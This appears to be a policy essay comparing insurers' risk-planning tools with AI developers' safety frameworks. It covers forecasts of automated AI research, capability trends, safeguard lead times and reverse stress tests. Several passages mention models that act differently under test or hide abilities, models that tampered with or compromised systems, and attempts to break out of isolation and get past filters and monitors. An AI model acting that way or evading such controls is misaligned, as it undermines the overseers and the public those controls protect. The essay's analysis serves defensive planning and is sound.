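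Projections of AI risk are weakest where they infer dangerous abilities from computing power. An insurer that doubles the number of similar houses it covers on a coast can expect claims to roughly double on average, but a developer that doubles its computing power can't so easily calculate whether its next model will help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A projection would therefore need wide ranges, but even a wide range can show that an upgrade that takes nine months has to start before the next test.

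Developers can reasonably defend their shorter horizon because they can withhold a dangerous model. If a developer's tests are reliable and it is willing to wait, it can test each model just before release and take as long as it needs to build the safeguards. A long forecast would then save the developer time and money but wouldn't make the public much safer.

This defence is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model, which begins before release. It also depends on the developer's willingness to wait while others proceed. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A developer that expects this pressure has more reason to start its safeguards early.

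An ORSA assesses threats to the insurer's own survival, while developers use safety frameworks mainly to assess harm to other people. But safety frameworks don't estimate how much money a developer would need to compensate those people. If AI developers adopted the ORSA without changing its purpose, they could therefore end up looking further ahead but considering a narrower set of losses.

### Slow harm is mostly left out

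The three developers concentrate on sudden or severe harm from particular abilities. Anthropic's August report covers sabotage by AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report does not cover mass job losses. Google covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI limits its tracked categories to risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

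California's SB 53 has a similar limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a model contributed to 60 deaths, the harm could count as catastrophic if they all happened in one attack, but not if they happened one at a time over several years.

Developers have practical reasons for this focus. Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but not whether people will lose the habit of checking the news for themselves over the next ten years. Other companies, schools and governments will also affect that result. Assessing every social change could also distract staff from the dangers they are best placed to prevent.

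Assessing one model at a time works especially badly for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose each new model increases some harmful form of dependence by 2%. Staff might reasonably call each increase immaterial, yet after ten models the total increase would be about 22%. To notice it, they would have to measure the combined effect of all the models over several years, as an insurer adds up its risks on one coast.

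The EU code goes furthest towards covering such harm. Besides the severe risks that every signatory must assess, developers must also consider whether their models could cause other large-scale harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This could include damage to democratic processes or economic security. The code doesn't specify how many years ahead developers must look, so they can consider a slow risk without estimating how it will grow.

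Anthropic covers some of these subjects outside its safety framework, in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year. The report concerns the whole firm and includes chapters on democracy, global stability, prosperity and whether everyone shares in AI's benefits. Its stated purpose is to define success under the company's charter and give evidence of progress. A yearly series could reveal a slow decline that tests of individual models miss, if Anthropic reports the same measures each year, including those that get worse.

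## Could severe AI risks arrive within one planning cycle?

Some severe AI risks could arrive well within one planning cycle. A four-year business plan that starts now runs until the end of 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. For a reverse mismatch, the threat must also arrive before the next assessment or before the safeguards are ready. Other AI risks may build up over decades, as climate damage does.

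### The developers' own targets

Automating AI research could bring forward every other risk. If models do most of the work of designing better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement, developers may have much less time between one dangerous ability and the next.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it met that goal. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they did 3.1 working days for every one done by the staff.

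AI agents still need human supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Researchers also rarely used agents for high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. The system would work under human supervision to advance both AI and the methods for keeping it safe. OpenAI met its previous target on time, though companies often miss theirs. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Anthropic's earliest plausible date for automated research is sooner, in early 2027.

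### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next, the loss over *N* pieces is:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models released since 2022. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI had tested all the models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,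 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

The steep part of the curve covers less than a year at one company, and OpenAI acknowledges using little test data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

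Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved greatly in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their pretraining loss barely changed, so a developer relying on it would have seen little reason to hurry.

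Broader measures don't show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall may not last. It would still have mattered to staff preparing safeguards, because a sudden jump leaves them less time even if progress slows afterwards.

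METR also found evidence of acceleration at Anthropic after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

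METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, sees a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, because it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. A one-off gain would raise the rate of progress but not keep raising it.

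### How long a task can AI complete?

METR also measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which it calls their time horizon. This is unrelated to a firm's planning horizon. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. It then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run unattended.

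Success is also spread less evenly across tasks than the definition suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the length of tasks AI could manage doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024, and the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the doubling time is now 4 to 4.5 months. At one doubling every four months, task length would grow eightfold in a year and about 4,000-fold over a four-year plan. The four-year figure is not reliable,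 but even eightfold growth in a year is far more than insurers' projections usually involve.

By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for the tests, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

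Statisticians have questioned the precise numbers more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress.

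A more serious objection comes from records of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with task lengths he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The index implied that the best AI in September 2026 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's own central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the index's figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

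Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the index's figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Researchers may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. But a large gap is still plausible, because METR says its tasks are much tidier than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

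Even with a 33-fold gap, the danger may arrive within the period a normal business plan covers. The gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the length of real tasks doubles only once a year, closing it would take about five years. The slower rate is worth taking seriously, because Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

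Progress can also be uneven across abilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model had improved at finding them in practice. A developer who had relied on the trend and scheduled a nine-month safeguard project to finish on the expected date would have been only two months into the work when the model arrived.

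### What do forecasters expect?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. The group now thinks something similar is likely. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. AI meets this standard when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is a higher standard than OpenAI has set for March 2028. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

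They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to futures that match METR's findings at Anthropic | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the benefit to software research from each gain on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
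| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, but the methods aren't independent. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. They took its estimate that progress was about 1.9 times the old rate, attributed 80% of the increase to AI, and concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, that figure is too high and several of the dates are probably too early.

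The group's past forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress then began to outpace their newer forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

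In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had changed their dates only slightly and felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even under his version of the model, there was less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group later inferred from METR's report. Less than three months after the August update, the whole group thought 2027 was likely.

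Cotra describes a similar surprise. In January 2026, her median forecast was that the best AI would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and she was 80% confident that the figure would be no more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated that a new Claude model could manage 12-hour tasks, up from about five hours for a model released ten weeks earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the estimate literally, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

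A developer that reviewed these forecasts every six months could have missed a revision of a year or more. The errors are a reason to plan for a range of dates, but not to assume that the danger is far away, because several recent forecasts gave dates that were too late.

### Two pauses between reviews

OpenAI has twice paused work in 2026 because of concerns that arose during research. After discovering a security problem in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research systems and improved monitoring. It announced that pause in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the second pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

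The two concerns arose about two months apart, and a yearly assessment could easily have missed both. OpenAI noticed them through its day-to-day work and could respond at once because switching off a training system takes very little time. Making the system safe enough to restart took longer. Some research resumed under stronger controls while other work remained on hold.

Pausing one model may not slow OpenAI much. In August, early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further security restrictions, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Over the following week, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the training work OpenAI examined. This gave OpenAI time to secure Astra, but researchers used more computing power for training and experiments with other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

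The two incidents at one company show that an AI developer's own research can create a safety concern faster than a scheduled review would find it. They can't show how often such problems will occur, or that either incident would have become severe.

### Will the effects take decades to spread?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better methods from the slower work of turning them into products and persuading people to use them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals, banks and governments will also need time to change their procedures, and they have good reason to be careful where mistakes could kill people.

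METR's recent results fit part of this argument. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Naam's figures also suggest that AI is less useful in ordinary work than its test scores imply. But OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of coding agents to daily use in less than eight months. An AI company is probably the easiest place to introduce AI, so this is little evidence of how quickly hospitals would adopt it, but automated AI research would also begin at AI companies.

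The disagreement therefore matters most for risks that depend on widespread adoption. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to change how they work, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. A developer can also run a dangerous model before it has any customers. Slow adoption gives society more time to deal with unemployment but little extra protection from these other threats.

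AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated decision-making, objected in 2025 to governing AI through speculation about superintelligence. The record of the forecasts gives this objection some support, since a law written around the AI Futures Project's August dates would have relied on outdated forecasts by November. Time spent on imagined systems also leaves less for the errors of systems already in use. But much of the case for preparing early doesn't depend on superintelligence. OpenAI paused its work because of problems that had already occurred, and it can plan around the date in its own research target.

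### A fast risk with three lead times

Suppose a developer has a four-year plan and reviews its risks every six months, so *H* = 48 months and *R* = 6 months. It worries that an automated AI researcher will be running inside the company before adequate safeguards are in place. *T* is the number of months until the researcher is running, and *L* is the lead time of the safeguards.

A new monitoring rule might take one month, and a larger security upgrade nine months. Moving the company's work onto isolated networks might take 24 months, since Anthropic doubted in May that it could do this within one to two years. The table shows what happens if the developer starts in early December 2026. The first three dates come from the forecasts and from OpenAI's target, which describe somewhat different systems.

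| Arrival date | *T* | 1-month safeguard | 9-month safeguard | 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 2 | 1 month early | 7 months late | 22 months late |
| July 2027 | 7 | 6 months early | 2 months late | 17 months late |
| March 2028 | 15 | 14 months early | 6 months early | 9 months late |
| December 2030 | 48 | 47 months early | 39 months early | 24 months early |

All four dates fall within the business plan, so a longer planning horizon would not help. If the researcher arrives in March 2028, the developer has an ordinary planning problem with the nine-month upgrade but a reverse mismatch with the isolated networks, even though the threat and the date are the same. If the researcher arrives in February, the six-month review interval is also too long, and the developer could miss its chance to introduce even the one-month rule.

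Nobody knows the arrival date, so it is more realistic to work with probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher has a 5% chance of arriving in each month, which gives a median wait of about 14 months. A sceptic who puts the monthly chance at 2% has a median of about 34 months. The chance that the safeguard comes too late is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴸ*, where *p* is the monthly chance:

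| Lead time | Fast forecast (5% a month) | Slow forecast (2% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 2% |
| 9 months | 37% | 17% |
| 24 months | 71% | 38% |

A developer that needs 24 months to finish the work faces about the same risk under the slow forecast as one that needs nine months faces under the fast forecast. Shortening the work from 24 months to nine would therefore reduce the risk about as much as the slow forecast being right instead of the fast one. The developer can't control which forecast is right, but it can shorten the work by designing the networks in advance, ordering equipment early and practising the move.

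Delaying the research would also provide more time, but if a developer moves its computing power to other models, the delay may only change which model becomes dangerous first.

### A risk that builds up slowly

Some AI risks could involve the same mismatch that Carney described. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their societies without a sudden attack or takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be sensible for the employer and cause no noticeable harm by itself.

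A short plan would leave out much of a gradual change. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on work, and the share falls by two percentage points a year as companies replace employees with AI. The share would be 52% after four years, which officials may regard as a manageable budget problem, but only 20% after 20 years, when the government would depend mainly on whoever owns the AI for its revenue.

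Suppose that people will lose most of their political influence in 20 years, and that preventing this requires new taxes, laws and institutions that would take 17 years to agree and establish. With *H* = 4, *T* = 20 and *L* = 17, now in years, work must start by year 3, which makes this a tragedy of the horizon. If a single tax reform were enough and took two years, society could safely wait until year 18 to start.

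Waiting may also make the remedy slower, because workers who can strike have more influence over a new law than people whose labour nobody needs. Suppose the remedy must be in place by year 20, would take ten years if it started now, and takes six months longer for each year of delay. If the lead time stayed at ten years, work could start as late as year 10. Because the lead time grows, work must start within about six years and eight months, by which point the remedy would take 13 years and four months. Delay therefore reduces the options, much as delay in cutting emissions uses up a carbon budget.

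The evidence for this risk is weaker than for climate change. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate how much warming it causes, but nobody has a comparable formula for political influence. Elections, courts and public ownership could also protect people whose work has lost its value. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable would give these institutions longer to adapt, but it wouldn't ensure that they begin adapting.

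An AI developer would achieve little just by assessing its risks over a longer period, because most of the harm would fall on other people, as with the factory that pollutes a town's land. Governments would have to do most of the work of reducing the risk, and their terms last about as long as a business plan covers. They may also have less time than a slow forecast suggests. If automated research arrives in the next few years and cuts the 20 years to ten, a remedy that takes 17 years would come seven years too late.

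## Which of the insurers' methods suit a threat with no known date?

Two of the insurers' methods work well without a date: reassessing whenever something important changes, and testing today's defences as if the danger had already arrived. Working backwards from a disaster may be more useful to an AI developer than to most insurers. Holding capital is the least suitable, because it can pay for a loss but not prevent it, and most of the harm from a severe AI failure would fall on people outside the firm.

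### Reassessing when something changes

Solvency II requires an insurer to carry out a new ORSA without delay after a significant change in its risks. If the imaginary coastal insurer buys a rival and doubles the number of homes it covers on the same coast, it can't wait for next year's assessment. The insurer has to notice such a change but doesn't have to predict when it will come.

Safety frameworks use the same idea. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. Many of their rules require the developer to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain ability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that such rules are compatible with a range of beliefs about the pace of AI, so somebody who expects the ability next year can agree to the same rule as somebody who expects it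 in 2045.

The trigger can also be an amount of training. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold yearly increase as its example of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, or 81-fold a year, it would take less than four. Unlike tests on a fixed calendar, these tests become more frequent when progress accelerates.

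In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities or a serious incident has occurred. When staff accept a risk, they also record the foreseeable conditions under which their justification might fail. Insurers could usefully keep a similar written list, because it is easier to check than a general duty to notice significant changes.

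OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how quickly a firm can respond to an event. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With suitable tools and no step-by-step human direction, Astra could find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI had started to tighten its safeguards while the evidence was still preliminary.

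### How a developer can miss the event

An insurer knows when it has bought a rival, but an AI developer usually learns that a model has gained an ability by testing it, and the results can be wrong.

Staff testing a model may fail to get its best performance. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better instructions or connect it to better tools. A model could therefore cross a threshold months after its last training run, without any change by the developer. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk assessment, along with the chance that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

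Tests can also become too easy. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some limit, and a test that every new model passes can't show this. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, warns that few suitable tests remain and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Open Philanthropy also thinks that tests of AI abilities are not on track to be good enough for if-then rules.

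Even a firm that notices an event may be slow to publish what it means. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It cited recent incidents, including some it had disclosed in June. Staff may have changed their view sooner, but the new rating appeared in a regular report about two months after the June disclosure.

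OpenAI avoids part of the problem by also reviewing a model when the company starts using it differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

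| Stage | Where OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment, with no internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's ordinary work, with access to the internet, messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Among the public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

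An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

A company will almost certainly know when it has given a model to its own staff, so this trigger doesn't depend on a test of the model's abilities. But a model can become dangerous during research, before the first review is due. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation at that stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

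Waiting to notice the event may also leave too little time to respond. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability on the day it appears, and the necessary security upgrade takes nine months, the developer must either stop using the model or run it without the upgrade until the work is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how many frameworks therefore include a promise to halt development if a worrying ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. A developer that wants to avoid halting needs a warning before the ability appears.

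### Margins held in advance

An insurer's margin is the capital it holds to meet its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which covers a one-in-200 loss over one year. An AI developer's safety buffer is the gap between the level of a model's ability at which the developer starts to prepare and the level it considers dangerous. Google creates such a buffer by setting its alert thresholds below its critical levels. OpenAI also allows for safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

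The buffer has to be wide enough to cover the lead time and the interval between tests. If a model's score rises by *g* points a month, the developer should start preparing no later than:

alert level = danger level − *g* × (*L* + *R*)

Suppose the danger level is 80 points, scores rise by two points a month, the developer tests every three months and the safeguards take six months. The alert level should be 62. If progress then doubles to four points a month and nobody changes the alert level, a model could pass 62 just after a test and score 74 at the next one. It would reach 80 six weeks later, four and a half months before the safeguards were ready. If abilities jump suddenly with scale, which Anthropic considers possible, a model could go straight from below 62 to above 80.

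A wide buffer costs money too, because the developer will sometimes build safeguards that it doesn't need yet. If the available tests can no longer rule anything out, a developer that follows OpenAI's cautious rule must treat every new model as dangerous. That may be prudent, but the threshold then no longer helps staff decide which models need the most attention.

Insurers can put a probability on their margin because they have long records of losses, but AI developers have very little loss history. If the annual chance of a disaster is constant, a developer would need about 598 years without one to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 0.5% (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). With three such years, it could rule out only chances above 63%. Insurers don't have records that long either, so they combine the records of thousands of properties with physical models of storms.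 This works because next year's hurricane will resemble earlier ones, but next year's AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

Even a perfectly calculated SCR would not protect the public from an AI disaster. Suppose a developer holds £5 billion of capital and a criminal uses its model to cause £40 billion of damage to hospitals and businesses. The capital could pay for only an eighth of the damage afterwards, and couldn't bring back anyone who had died. Harm can also occur before a developer releases a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal tests in 2026.

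Capital requirements could still help indirectly. An insurer that buys reinsurance may be allowed to hold less capital, and a government could similarly let a developer with better safeguards hold less. The developer would then save money by preventing harm to other people. But the government would first have to measure how much the safeguards reduced the risk, which is difficult without a loss history.

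### Assuming the danger arrives tomorrow

In the 2019 climate test, British insurers applied the climate of 2100 to the policies they already had. An AI developer can similarly assume that a dangerous ability appears tomorrow in a model its staff already use, while the filters, passwords, monitoring systems and people on duty stay the same. The developer doesn't need a forecast for this, so disagreements about whether the ability will arrive in 2027 or 2035 don't affect the test.

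OpenAI has planned in a similar way. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening its defences accordingly.

Suppose a developer assumes that, starting tomorrow, its internal model will be able to break into well-protected systems and will attempt something harmful in 1,000 sessions a month. An automatic filter blocks 95% of the attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. If those rates apply to every session, five attempts a month succeed.

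Staff then trace where the model runs and find that 4% of sessions bypass both defences because of an old software setting. Those sessions let through 40 attempts and the others about five, for a total of 45. Improving the filter from 95% to 99% would reduce the total only to 41, while correcting the setting would bring it back to five. The developer should therefore fix the setting first, even though nobody has estimated when the model will become dangerous.

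Gaps like this occur in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted 11 months. Anthropic downgraded the verdict of its February assessment, which had relied on safeguards that didn't cover everyone. Tracing the contractors' sessions, as in the invented example, might have revealed the gap sooner.

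The developer should also measure how long it takes to respond. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the central control system fails. In September, its monitoring detected a problem within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. If people still need two hours to decide, cutting the 35 seconds to zero will hardly help. The developer would gain more by letting the person on duty halt the model before the cause is known.

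Finally, staff can list the safeguards that were missing and how long each would take to put in place. A monitoring rule might take a month and a security upgrade nine months. Since the danger could come at any time, the developer has good reason to start the upgrade now and introduce the rule in the meantime.

Assuming a sudden shock exaggerated insurers' losses, because they had decades to adapt. The assumption is more realistic for AI, since a new model can gain an ability between one test and the next. The larger problem is that staff must test their defences against a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, but a later model may find a route that they missed. Staff can partly compensate by giving the attacking models an advantage, such as a map of the network or a working password.

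A government could set the same shock for every developer, as the PRA did for insurers, and compare the results. It would have to keep some details secret, because a list of each company's weakest defences would help criminals.

### Working backwards from a disaster

Insurers have had mixed experiences with reverse stress tests, which start from failure and look for its causes. When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority consulted on its new climate rules in 2025, 13 respondents discussed these tests. Some supported them as a way to make a firm's assessment more rigorous. Others argued that an insurer would learn little from a scenario in which climate change alone destroyed it, and that climate should instead be one factor in the reverse stress tests firms already ran. Some also considered the tests too complex and expensive for what they revealed.

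The PRA made the tests optional but thought they could help a firm understand the risks it had chosen to accept and spot emerging ones, especially if it was heavily exposed.

The insurers' complaint applies less to a leading AI developer. The coastal insurer can raise its prices every year, so a scenario in which climate change alone ruins it has to be extreme, and the board may learn little from it. A developer has no equivalent of repricing if somebody steals its most dangerous model. The developer is also heavily exposed, and the PRA thought the test most relevant to heavily exposed firms.

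An insurer starts from its own collapse, but an AI developer would have to start from harm to others. If it started from its own collapse, it might study lawsuits, lost customers and a shortage of funding, and overlook a disaster that killed thousands of people but left the company solvent.

For example, staff might suppose that criminals have used a stolen copy of the model to shut down a country's hospitals. Somebody must have copied the model, moved it out of the company and run it without being stopped. Staff ask how each step could have happened. Copying the model normally requires two people's approval, but they discover that an emergency procedure lets one person do it alone. They can change that procedure in a week without knowing how likely a theft is or when it might happen.

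This method can also test a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

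A safety case uses evidence to argue that a disaster is unlikely. Staff can check it by assuming that the disaster happened and asking which claim must have been false. Anthropic's August report claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment (behaviour its developers don't intend) would probably do little harm, and that the company has considered the threats well enough. If one false claim would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs another safeguard that doesn't depend on that claim.

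Reverse stress tests don't show how likely a disaster is, and staff could invent disasters forever. Staff may also choose disasters that their existing safeguards prevent. Outsiders could reduce that temptation by choosing the disaster, but they would need enough access to the firm to check its answers.

### Agreeing to slow the threat down

An insurer can't postpone a storm, but an AI developer partly controls when a dangerous model arrives, because it decides what to train. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A developer's control over timing is only partial because a rival may build the same ability while that developer waits.

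At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass it. Altman and Brockman argue that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, while under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do.

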